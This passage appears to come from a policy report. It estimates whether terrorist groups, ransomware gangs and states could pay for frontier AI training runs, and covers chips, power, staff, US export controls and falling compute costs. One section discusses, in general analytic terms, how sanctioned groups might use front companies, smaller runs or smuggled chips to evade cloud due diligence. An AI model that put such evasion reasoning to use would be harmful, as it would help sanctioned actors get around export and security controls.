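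Al-Shabaab offers the clearest comparison between an armed group and the state it is fighting. *Armed Group Economic Policy* (Roberts, Jackson and Weigand, 2025) discusses two estimates of the group's annual revenue. The first, based on interviews with 70 business owners, officials and defectors, was about $180 million around 2019, nearly half of it from the capital, Mogadishu, which the government controls. The second, from UN experts using a different method, was over $150 million for 2023. The Somali federal government collected $135 million in taxes in the earlier period and $190 million in 2023. Roberts and colleagues warn that payers may understate what they hand over and that the group's supporters may exaggerate. No newer total has appeared. The UN experts who monitor the group had little time to study its finances for their *Final report of the Panel of Experts pursuant to resolution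 2713 (2023)* (2025) because their finance specialist started only two weeks before the reporting period ended.

A $160 million run would consume about a year of al-Shabaab's revenue. The smaller Somali branch of Islamic State would have needed forty years of income, based on the estimated $4 million a year it was making before a government offensive broke up most of its forces in 2025. According to the *Thirty-seventh report of the Analytical Support and Sanctions Monitoring Team* (2026), by a UN body that tracks al-Qaeda and Islamic State, the al-Qaeda affiliate JNIM, which operates in Mali and its neighbours, reportedly received a single ransom of around $50 million. That would cover less than a third of the run.

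Islamic State was far richer when it ruled large parts of Iraq and Syria. *Caliphate in Decline* (Heißner, Neumann and colleagues, 2017) estimated its revenue at up to $1.9 billion in 2014 and no more than $870 million in 2016, as it lost the people and oil fields it had taxed and plundered. These estimates rely on open sources and have wide ranges. The group now has about 3,000 fighters across Iraq and Syria, and its peak income is a poor guide to what it can afford today.

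Groups with popular support can also raise sums on this scale. Roberts and colleagues report that Myanmar's National Unity Government, an exiled civilian government that opposes the military regime, has raised more than $50 million by selling bonds to emigrants and nearly $100 million by selling virtual shares in seized military property. The total is close to the price of a 10^26 FLOP training run. But the donors were paying for a war against the regime, and they would probably not give again to an organisation that spent the money on a language model.

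### Criminal groups

Ransomware gangs lock victims' computers or steal their files, then demand payment. Their income is easier to measure than that of most criminals because victims usually pay in cryptocurrency, and the transfers are recorded on a public ledger. Chainalysis, a company that traces such transfers, counted about $814 million in ransom payments in 2024, down from $1.25 billion in 2023. These totals can rise as investigators link more accounts to known gangs.

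Dozens of gangs share this money. American prosecutors alleged in 2024 that LockBit, one of the most active for several years, had extracted at least $500 million since it began. Most of it went to the affiliates who carried out the attacks, and the alleged developer of the software kept about a fifth, or $100 million. Even in one of the most successful gangs on record, the central figure therefore made less in more than four years than a $160 million training run costs.

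Mexican drug cartels may well earn more, but no comparable record exists. Roberts and colleagues describe groups that have moved from drugs into mining, agriculture and taxing local businesses, including control over packing and transport in the avocado trade, but do not estimate the groups' total income. Estimates of cartel income usually multiply uncertain drug quantities by uncertain prices, and they often cover the whole trade rather than one organisation's profits. They are therefore a poor basis for judging what any cartel could spend on computing.

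### Why revenue is not disposable money

An armed group that takes in $180 million can spend only part of it on a new project, because it has to pay fighters, buy weapons and look after the people whose support or obedience it needs. Hezbollah's fighters earn $500–700 a month, according to Soliman. At the middle of that range, $160 million would pay more than 22,000 fighters for a year. A group recovering from a war also has more urgent uses for its money than a training run. Soliman reports that Hezbollah gave about $1 billion to 50,000 families affected by its latest war with Israel, and asked Iran for a further $2 billion to rebuild.

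Groups that govern territory have even more commitments. The Houthis collect taxes and customs duties as a state would, but the UN panel noted in 2024 that part of this revenue must go to essential services. In Myanmar, the Karen National Union runs schools, health services and local police. Al-Shabaab gives part of its religious tax to the collectors, often clan elders, whose cooperation keeps the system working.

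Al-Shabaab seems to have a surplus. The UN experts concluded in 2025 that it raises more than enough to fund its insurgency, and Roberts and colleagues describe investments in businesses and property. Nobody has published an estimate of the surplus's size. If the group saved a tenth of its revenue, it would need about nine to eleven years to put aside $160 million. By then, a model trained for that price would be far behind the frontier.

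The available evidence also shows no sign that such groups want to train their own models. The UN monitoring team found in early 2026 that terrorist groups had become better at using AI, mainly for propaganda, but the team did not consider this a step change in their abilities. Producing propaganda requires only access to someone else's model.

State militaries face a milder version of the same problem. China reported to the United Nations that equipment made up 42.4% of its military spending in 2024, the highest share on record, as CSIS notes. The rest went on personnel, training and maintenance. The same share of the official 2025 budget would be around $105 billion. A $160 million run would take 0.15% of that, but a $40 billion programme would take 38%, at the expense of ships, aircraft and missiles the PLA has been planning for years. France spent $21.1 billion on equipment in 2025, so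 it could not fund a $40 billion programme even by cancelling every other equipment purchase.

Governments can choose to raise their military budgets. Spain raised its military spending by 50% in 2025. India increased its planned spending on military aircraft by half during the year, after its conflict with Pakistan. Germany changed its fiscal rules so that it could borrow for defence. Each of these decisions followed a threat or an alliance commitment that politicians could cite. A proposal to train a language model would have to compete with tanks and ammunition for the same new money. Ukraine spent 40% of its GDP on its military in 2025 and relied on $52 billion from its partners to support the state budget, so it had very little money for anything else.

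Somalia is in the worst position, because a $160 million training run would leave $39 million of its military budget for an army at war. A poor state and a rich insurgency can have almost the same income and be equally unable to spend it on AI.

### What militaries spend on AI

No government publishes a total for military AI spending that can be compared with another country's. Some of the work is secret, and officials disagree about what to count. They might count a drone that uses image recognition as an aircraft, an AI system or both.

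*Harnessed Lightning* (Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy, 2021), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, provides the best-known estimate for China. Based on a few hundred AI-related contracts in Chinese military purchase records from 2020, it estimates that the PLA was spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI-related systems and equipment. The records left out much classified work, so the true figure could have been considerably higher, and spending has probably grown since. An annual budget of $1.6 billion is about 0.5% of China's 2025 military budget and would pay for ten training runs at $160 million each. However, the contracts were for many kinds of AI and date from before the release of ChatGPT.

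Figures for US military AI spending depend heavily on what is counted as AI. The Pentagon requested $1.8 billion for AI in fiscal year 2025, about 0.2% of US military expenditure as SIPRI measures it. For 2026 it requested $13.4 billion for autonomy and autonomous systems. Most of that was for uncrewed aircraft, vessels and vehicles, so the two requests are not comparable measures of AI spending.

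Even $13.4 billion is only a third of Anthropic's compute bill at its latest quarterly rate. On these figures, neither military has been spending as much as a leading AI company, although both could afford to. Either could still have secretly paid for a single training run, because the cost would be too small to notice in the published totals.

### What a state could mobilise

A government that treated AI as a national emergency could pay for it from outside the military budget. According to CSIS, the military accounts for only 5.1% of Chinese government spending, which implies total spending of about $6.6 trillion a year. A $40 billion programme would be 0.6% of that total.

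In *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?*, written for Epoch AI, Berg and Ho (2025) considered a US AI project on the scale of the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme. Yearly spending on those projects peaked at about 0.4% and 0.8% of GDP, equivalent to roughly $120 billion and $245 billion a year in today's economy. They estimated that the larger sum could support a training run of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP by the end of 2027, two thousand times the 10^26 FLOP of the $160 million run.

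The result depends on several generous assumptions. The government would have to start quickly, sustain the spending, and concentrate the country's AI chips in one project. Chips would have to keep improving at the usual rate, and the project would need several gigawatts of electricity in time. Berg and Ho estimated what might be possible with strong political will, and did not predict that the United States would try. Amazon and Alphabet alone have since planned to invest about $375 billion in 2026, about 50% more than an Apollo-sized project would cost. A government that wanted the largest possible training run might therefore gain more by taking control of existing data centres than by paying for new ones.

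At the same 0.4–0.8% of GDP, a Chinese project would cost about $80–160 billion a year. That is between a quarter and a half of China's military budget, which SIPRI puts at 1.7% of GDP, and two to four times Anthropic's current compute bill, though China might not find enough chips to spend it on. The same share of Spain's GDP would be about $8–15 billion a year. Spain could train frontier models with that at 2026 costs, but even with a national project as demanding as Apollo, it would spend far less on compute than Anthropic does.

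## Chips, electricity and skilled staff that money may not secure

### Chips that work as one machine

At 35% utilisation, a training run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 80 million chip-hours. A developer who wants to finish in 90 days has 2,160 hours, and so needs

80,000,000 ÷ 2,160 ≈ 37,000 H100s

running day and night. A more patient developer could spread the work over a year and use about 9,000, but the frontier would have moved on by the time the model was ready.

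The chips also need very fast connections between them, because they are all training the same model. Each group of chips processes its own share of the text and calculates how the parameters should change. The cluster then has to combine these changes before the next step, so that every copy of the model stays the same. In the earlier example of 400 billion parameters and 40 trillion tokens, updating the parameters after every 40 million tokens means a million updates, or about one every eight seconds. Each update involves 400 billion numbers, or 800 gigabytes at 16 bits each. A one-gigabit office internet connection would take almost two hours to carry that much data.

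Large clusters avoid this problem by using dedicated networks that are hundreds of times faster and by splitting the model so that each chip exchanges only some of the numbers. Volunteers have trained much smaller models across the internet by exchanging updates less often, but 37,000 chips spread across forty cities are not a substitute for a frontier cluster.

Nvidia could easily supply such a cluster. Epoch AI expects it to ship 5.9 million chips in 2026, equal in computing power to 23 million H100s. At that rate, Nvidia would ship the equivalent of 37,000 H100s every 14 hours. But a few companies buy most of the chips. According to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Anyone who needs a large cluster soon will probably have to rent it from a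 big cloud company or a smaller specialist.

### Electricity and buildings

An H100 draws about 1,453 watts, including its share of the server and other computing equipment, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). A cluster of 37,000 needs about 54 megawatts, roughly as much as 42,000 American homes. Cooling and other building services can add 10% to 70%. Newer chips need less power for the same work. About 15,000 of Nvidia's GB200s would in theory match the cluster's computing power while drawing 31 megawatts.

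Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has the computing power of 81,000 H100s, draws 170 megawatts and cost $6.4 billion. At 35% utilisation, it could complete 10^26 FLOP in about six weeks. Huawei's chips are less efficient than Nvidia's, so the site uses nearly 50% more power than H100s of the same total capacity would.

A twentieth of a gigawatt site would be enough for a single run of 10^26 FLOP, and the leading American developers use far more electricity than that. OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 could have powered about 35 clusters of 37,000 H100s each. Amazon's Project Rainier campus in Indiana, built for Anthropic, had passed 600 megawatts by late 2025. A gigawatt site takes about two years to build, and extra money can shorten that only by a limited amount, so a buyer in a hurry has to take over existing capacity,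 as Anthropic did with xAI's Colossus 1.

### Skilled staff

Junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Their counterparts at DeepSeek earn $100,000–200,000, about half as much even after adjusting for lower prices in China. A hundred people at the American rate would cost $35 million a year, much less than the chip time for a large training run. Experienced researchers cost more, and the richest companies often poach them from one another.

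Experience is harder to buy. DeepSeek and the Allen Institute publish detailed accounts of their methods, but papers mostly describe what worked. They leave out many of the failed experiments, the early signs that a run is going wrong, and the daily work of finding faulty machines among thousands. Engineers learn these things by running large clusters, which few organisations have. Inexperience also increases the number of chips a team needs. A team that reached only 15% utilisation would need about 87,000 H100s to finish in 90 days.

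Know-how does spread, though, because researchers change jobs and gossip, and because it helps a great deal to know that something can be done. Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures. A small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, several other companies produced their own within months, some with several times less training compute.

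A newcomer would probably find copying harder than the teams that copied o1 did, because those teams already had experienced researchers and working clusters. A large state can train engineers in its own universities, as China has done, but this takes years, and the state also has to keep them. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there, and Epoch AI suspects that higher pay is part of the reason.

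### US export controls in late 2026

China has the money, the electricity and many of the engineers for frontier training, but it cannot freely buy the best chips. Since October 2022, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has restricted exports of advanced chips and the machines that make them. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client briefing from the American law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the aim as limiting the compute that Chinese companies can obtain for military or civilian frontier models.

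The restrictions also apply to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. BIS introduced this licence requirement in November 2023 and confirmed in May 2026 that it was still in force (CM Trade Law, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026). Without it, a Chinese company could order chips through an office in another country.

In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for licences to export certain chips to China, including Nvidia's H200, a more capable relative of the H100. The conditions in the Federal Register limit shipments of each product to half the volume sold for use in the United States, and require buyers to screen out unauthorised remote users.

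*US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told Congress in July that only a "very small quantity" of H200s had reached China despite US approvals. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* describes Kessler pressing staff to approve sales faster, so reluctance in Washington doesn't fully explain the low volume. China's push to meet most of its demand from domestic suppliers may be another reason.

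Export controls still left a large gap for rented chips. BIS said in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore legally use chips in a Malaysian data centre that it could not have imported. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to give BIS clear authority over remote access, according to Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act*. In November, BIS issued an interim final rule on remote access under its existing powers.

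The new rule took effect on 19 November 2026. A supplier now needs a licence to provide advanced chips if it knows that they will go into a data centre offering "significant" compute to companies based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so it counts as

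1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800 units

and the threshold corresponds to about 760 H100s. That is 2% of the cluster for a 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP. A Chinese company that rented just under the limit would need about 12 years to finish the run. It could not simply rent a second batch elsewhere and connect the two, because the rule counts linked data centres together.

Data centres that already serve such customers have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for exporting advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where American officials see a high risk of diversion. It exempts American companies that meet reporting requirements, and the recommendation systems of online shops and social media (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). The details could change, since BIS is taking public comments until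 January.

The market had begun to tighten before the rule came in. Nvidia told its cloud partners to keep at least 51% of their capacity for non-Chinese customers, according to Downing's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (2026). The research firm SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies have delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). SemiAnalysis expects some Chinese developers to move training back to China but keep using foreign data centres to serve customers.

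### What China can make or smuggle

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will make 1.5 million of them in 2026. Together they would have the computing power of 880,000 Nvidia H100s, less than 4% of Nvidia's output for the year. Huawei's best current chip performs about half as many operations per second as an H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022.

The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Chinese factories make little of it. Epoch AI thinks Huawei will reach its 2026 chip total by using up foreign memory that it stockpiled or smuggled, and by fitting half the chips with a slower type. Huawei designed the chips with slower memory for running models rather than training them. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's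 through 2028. Peddie (2026), in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, reports that Huawei admits it cannot keep up with demand.

Export controls also restrict China's access to the machines that print the finest circuits, so Chinese factories fit only about half as many transistors into a given area as the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips. Huawei compensates by linking more chips together. Its 384-chip system draws nearly four times as much power as comparable Nvidia equipment, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. China generates more electricity than any other country, so it can tolerate some of this inefficiency. Poor software is another handicap. In *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Epoch AI describes the programming tools for Chinese chips as buggy and badly documented, and expects developers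 to prefer Western chips whenever they can get them.

Smuggling has added a lot to China's supply of AI chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into the country through 2025, about a third of its AI compute. The range is wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million, because smugglers leave only indirect traces, such as mismatched trade records. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. SemiAnalysis separately estimates more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips, enough power for about a million H100s.

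These quantities are much smaller than American supplies but far more than a single training run needs. All of Huawei's 2026 chips could perform 10^26 FLOP in about four days at 35% utilisation. In practice they would be slower, but a cluster equivalent to 37,000 H100s would still use only 4% of the year's production. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, says it has trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips, a claim that Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines. The Chinese state could therefore assemble enough chips for a frontier training run if it prioritised the project.

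China would have much more trouble matching a leading American company's whole research programme. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), Anthropic was using the equivalent of about 1.2 million H100s at the end of 2025, and OpenAI 1.7 million. Huawei's 2026 output is less than either figure, and Chinese companies also need those chips to serve their users. Even if Beijing doubled its spending on AI, it might not get twice as many chips.

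### The compute gap between Chinese and American developers

In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, and OpenAI spent even more. Export controls explain only part of this difference. China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, so they would struggle to pay for clusters as large as American ones even if they could buy the chips. The Chinese government could cover the shortage of money fairly quickly, but not the shortage of chips.

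Companies with less compute can try to use it more efficiently by inventing better methods, copying other companies' methods, or training on the outputs of stronger models (distillation). Epoch AI argues that these approaches only narrow the gap if they help companies with less compute more than their rivals. If both adopt the same method, a tenfold difference remains tenfold. New methods often take a lot of compute to test, which favours the company with more of it, and that company can copy methods too. Distillation does favour the company that is behind, but Epoch AI doubts that it makes up for a tenfold difference.

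Analysts disagree about whether the gap is widening. In April 2026, Epoch AI's tentative view was that the overall difference in compute had not changed much, and that this explained why Chinese models had stayed fairly close to American ones. Tang Jie of Z.ai has said the distance between Chinese and American AI may be growing. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that China's chip shortage will worsen as demand grows, unless Washington allows large sales of H200s. It calculates that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029.

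The disagreement arises partly from measuring different things. Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's leading AI chips at the end of 2025, a falling share, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. But that figure excludes chips they rented abroad, so the gap in usable compute may have been steadier than the gap in ownership. The November rule now threatens access to those rented chips. Horinger has only 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, and Epoch AI expects it to grow by about three-quarters by early 2028. The hardware gap is therefore likely to widen over the next year or two. Chinese models may also fall further behind, depending on how much they can gain from better methods.

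### Sanctioned and clandestine groups

A lawful company outside the embargoed countries can avoid most of these problems by renting computing capacity, as OpenAI and Anthropic do. A start-up in Paris with $160 million can contract with a cloud company for the chips, network, power and technicians without building anything itself. It may have to wait or pay extra when capacity is short.

Hezbollah or al-Shabaab would need a front company to sign that contract, because American law forbids companies to do business with designated terrorist groups. The November rule requires data centres to carry out "robust due diligence" on who owns and controls their customers (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). But that requirement concerns customers with ties to embargoed countries, so a front company in Dubai with well-hidden owners might not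 attract attention. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot know how China is using compute unless providers are required to identify their customers; the same lack of information would help a militia.

The smuggling trade shows how often checks fail. The median estimate for chips smuggled to China is 18 times what a 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP needs. Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US officials suspect of passing Nvidia chips to China, reportedly made deals with Nvidia worth $12 billion. But unlike an armed group, Chinese buyers can pass as ordinary technology businesses, they have large sums to spend every year, and nobody in China is likely to shut them down once the chips arrive. A militia's front company would have to explain the source of $160 million to a cloud provider and then keep its cover for three months, and the provider could cut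 off access at any time.

Splitting the order among many providers would attract less attention, but it is mostly impractical because the chips need fast links between them. Forty-nine clusters of 760 chips in different places would provide enough chips, but without those links they could not work as one machine.

Buying the chips and hiding them would be even harder. At $40,000 each, including servers and networking, 37,000 H100s cost about $1.5 billion. The site would need a large power connection and rows of cooling equipment. Epoch AI estimated Horinger's capacity partly from satellite images of such equipment. These images don't show who is using a building or what for, so a site in a busy industrial zone might pass as an ordinary data centre. A site in territory that an enemy air force watches and bombs would be very exposed. A friendly government could provide the land, power and protection,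 but the project would then depend on a state.

Even armed groups that could pay engineers would struggle to recruit them. Fifty engineers at $350,000 each would cost $17.5 million a year, which the richest groups could afford. But people with these skills can earn such salaries legally, and few would risk prison for the same money. Every additional recruit could also inform on the project. A front company might hire engineers who believed they were building an ordinary product, since pretraining looks much the same whatever the model is for, but it would still have to persuade experienced people to join an unknown company.

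### Smaller runs

Most of these obstacles are smaller for runs that need fewer chips. The table gives the requirements for a 90-day run on H100s at 35% utilisation. Epoch AI estimates that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP.

| Training compute | H100s | Computing power draw | Rent at $2 an hour | Multiple of the US licence threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
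| 10^26 FLOP | 37,000 | 54 megawatts | $160 million | 49 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 3,700 | 5.4 megawatts | $16 million | 5 |
| 4 × 10^24 FLOP (DeepSeek-R1) | 1,500 | 2.2 megawatts | $6.4 million | 2 |
| 10^24 FLOP | 370 | 0.5 megawatts | $1.6 million | 0.5 |

A cluster for a run the size of R1's would fit into part of an ordinary commercial data centre, where satellite images would show nothing unusual. A $6 million contract would be easier to disguise than a $160 million one, and many more companies could supply the chips. Export controls would also be less effective, because a Chinese company could rent 750 H100s abroad, just under the licence threshold, and complete a run of that size in about six months.

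Sanctions apply to contracts of any size, but small ones are easier to hide. As training runs get smaller, the need for skilled people falls more slowly than the need for chips. A small cluster breaks down less often and needs fewer engineers to maintain it, but somebody still has to prepare the data, choose the settings and recognise when training is going wrong.

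## How fast the price of a given capability falls

A small training budget buys a more capable model every year, because chips get cheaper and researchers find ways to train models with less computation. The leading developers benefit too, but they also keep raising their budgets, so the price of training a frontier model has been rising, about 3.5-fold a year by Epoch AI's estimate. Meanwhile, the price of matching any particular older model has been falling.

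*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) reports that the cost of training a program to classify photographs in ImageNet, a standard test collection, with 93% accuracy fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021. Language models have followed a similar path. Training GPT-3 took at least $4.6 million of rented computing in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic said it could match GPT-3 for a tenth of that. OpenAI had meanwhile moved on to GPT-4, which cost far more to train than GPT-3.

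### The access effect and the performance effect

Pilz and colleagues describe how money turns into performance in two steps:

FLOP = f_h(dollars)

performance = f_a(FLOP)

The function f_h improves when a dollar buys more computation, as chips get better or cheaper. The function f_a improves when developers find better algorithms, which here include network design, the training procedure and the choice of data. Compute efficiency combines the two and measures the performance a developer gets for a given amount of money.

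When compute efficiency rises, a given level of performance costs less, so more actors can reach it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. A given budget also buys a better model, so the actors with the largest budgets can reach a level of performance that no one has reached before, which they call the performance effect.

They illustrate the two effects with a large investor, a mid-sized company and an individual, none of whom can yet train a model with some new capability, such as finding exploitable flaws in software. After one round of improvements, the large investor can. After another, the company can too, and eventually the individual can. But by then the large investor has a much better model, and may have found further capabilities that nobody else can reproduce.

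The example makes three assumptions that are not quite true: that everyone's budget stays constant, that everyone learns about improvements at the same time, and that nobody uses a model someone else has trained. For instance, leading companies' spending on training rose thirtyfold between 2013 and 2021, which widened their lead beyond what the example implies.

### Measured rates

Average performance per dollar spent on AI chips has risen 49% a year since 2023, after adjusting for inflation, according to Epoch AI. It hardly changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. At 49% a year, cheaper chips alone would take eleven and a half years to cut the price of a training run to a hundredth.

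Algorithms have improved faster, as measured by the drop in computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, found that matching AlexNet, a famous image classifier from 2012, took 44 times less computation by 2019, an improvement of about 1.7-fold a year. For language models, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) compared how well 230 systems predicted text and estimated an improvement of about threefold a year from 2012 to 2023.

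A newer estimate is twice as high. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, collected 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Most benchmarks are useful for only a year or two before models answer nearly everything correctly. So the researchers fitted a statistical model that places every AI model and every benchmark on one scale, in the way that chess ratings make it possible to compare players who have never met. They then related a model's capability C to its training compute F:

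C = k × ln(F) + b

Here k is the gain in capability from more computation, and b stands for the quality of the algorithms. To estimate k, the researchers compared larger and smaller models within three generations of Meta's Llama family, since the models in each generation share a training recipe. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models of their time, b rose by 0.297 a year. The computation needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of

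e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

each year. The weak point is k. The first two Llama generations imply a fivefold and a fourfold yearly gain, but the third implies twentyfold, and the researchers could not explain why. Their full range runs from no progress at all to fiftyfold. When they followed the models with the most efficient algorithms instead of the most capable ones, the central estimate rose from sixfold to ninefold.

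*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the nonprofit research institute MIRI, gives higher figures. It tracked the least computation that any model from 2023 to 2025 had needed to reach a given score, and found that this fell 16- to 60-fold a year, including gains from post-training. The upper end depends on models such as Grok 3, whose developers used a huge amount of computation to make up for inefficient methods, so almost any later model looks like a great advance by comparison. Some capability levels without these outliers still show gains of 16- to 26-fold a year, so sixfold may be too low for recent years.

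The savings from better chips and better algorithms multiply. With a 1.49-fold annual gain from chips, the cost of training a given capability falls about 4.5-fold a year if algorithms contribute threefold, and about ninefold if they contribute sixfold. In 2024 CNAS projected that this cost would fall a thousandfold in five years, or about fourfold a year, which fits the older estimates. At ninefold a year, it would fall nearly 60,000-fold in five years, bringing a $160 million run below $3,000, but a few years of benchmark scores are weak evidence for so large a fall.

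Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the price of running a model to reach a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. That rate applies to actors who only want to use a model, not to those who want to train one. Part of the fall comes from small models that are cheap to run but can be expensive to create, because the developer trained them for longer than usual or distilled them from a larger model.

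### How many years a smaller budget costs

These rates make it possible to estimate how far an actor with less money trails the frontier. If compute efficiency multiplies by g each year, then after t years a budget goes as far as a budget g^t times larger would have gone at the start. A follower matches today's frontier model when own budget × g^t equals today's frontier budget, so

years behind = ln(frontier budget ÷ own budget) ÷ ln(g)

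The table applies the formula to a frontier run of $160 million, the price worked out earlier for 10^26 FLOP.

| Own budget for the run | Share of the frontier budget | Years behind at 4.5-fold a year | Years behind at ninefold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $16 million | 10% | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| $1.6 million | 1% | 3.1 | 2.1 |
| $160,000 | 0.1% | 4.6 | 3.1 |
| $16,000 | 0.01% | 6.1 | 4.2 |

Every tenfold cut in the budget adds the same number of years to an actor's delay, so even very large differences in wealth lead to fairly modest delays. But the estimated delay is only as accurate as the value used for g. Across the full range that Ho and colleagues give for algorithms, an actor with 1% of the frontier budget could be anywhere from one year to more than eleven years behind.

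The formula also treats the frontier budget as fixed at the moment the follower sets out. If frontier budgets keep growing 3.5-fold a year and the follower's stays the same, each new frontier model takes longer to match than the last. At a ninefold gain, the delay grows by

ln(3.5) ÷ ln(9) ≈ 0.57 years

for every year that passes. A follower who starts 2.1 years behind would be 4.4 years behind the models released four years later. Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP suggests that the budgets for final runs may be growing more slowly than this, at least at one company.

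A poor actor usually does better to wait for the price to fall than to save up. Al-Shabaab would need about a decade to save $160 million from a tenth of its revenue, but the price of the same capability should fall to $16 million within twelve to eighteen months. It could save that much in roughly one year. The model would be well behind the frontier, and sanctions would still be an obstacle.

Better algorithms also weaken export controls somewhat. The American licence threshold for rented computing counts the chips' processing performance, so lower chip prices alone don't let a Chinese company do more under it. But a 90-day training run that needs 37,000 H100s today would fit under the threshold of about 760 after 2.2 years if algorithms improve sixfold a year, or after 3.5 years if they improve threefold a year.

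### The price of GPT-2

GPT-2, which OpenAI trained in 2019, was among the first models to write several coherent paragraphs. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) puts its training cost at $25,000–50,000, but the source for that figure is a technology website. Andrej Karpathy, an OpenAI co-founder, estimated the cost at about $43,000 from the chips and hours involved. In January 2026 he reported that his open-source program nanochat could train a model that beat GPT-2 on a set of standard tests in three hours on eight H100s, for about $73.

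That is a 340- to 680-fold fall in seven years, or 2.3- to 2.5-fold a year, well below the 4.5-fold a year that the older estimates imply. If better and cheaper chips contributed 1.4- to 1.5-fold a year, better algorithms contributed about 1.5- to 1.8-fold. One example can't settle the rate, and the comparison depends on the choice of tests. But Karpathy and other contributors worked hard to bring the cost down, so a lack of effort probably doesn't explain the slow rate.

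### Methods that pay off only at scale

A good explanation for why GPT-2 got cheaper so slowly is that some innovations save little or no computation in a small training run but a great deal in a large one. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers for the mixture of experts, a design in which each token passes through only part of the network. It might save about 10% of the computation in a run of 10^20 FLOP and 75% in a run of 10^25 FLOP.

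Earlier work had implied that algorithms became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this by replacing individual components of a small modern language model with older versions and measuring how much more computation it needed to reach the same performance. Most components made less than a twofold difference. All the changes they tested, including the switch from the older type of network, gave a combined gain of 7.9-fold, compared with 21.7-fold if the individual gains are multiplied. Even with a generous allowance for innovations they did not test, they could explain less than a hundredfold gain at small scale.

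The researchers found the missing gains when they varied the size of the models. Before 2017, most language models were LSTMs, networks that read a text one token after another. Nearly all current models are transformers, which process the tokens of a text in parallel. The transformer needed 7.9 times less computation than the LSTM to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times less to reach a higher one. Extrapolating to the larger runs of 2023, the researchers could account for a 3,360-fold gain. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain came from the transformer and a better rule for dividing computation between a larger model and more data, two changes whose value grows with size.

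If this is right, large developers have gained at the usual rates, but someone with a few thousand dollars has gained much less. At the GPT-2 rate of about 2.4-fold a year, the actor in the table with $16,000 would be more than ten years behind the frontier instead of four to six.

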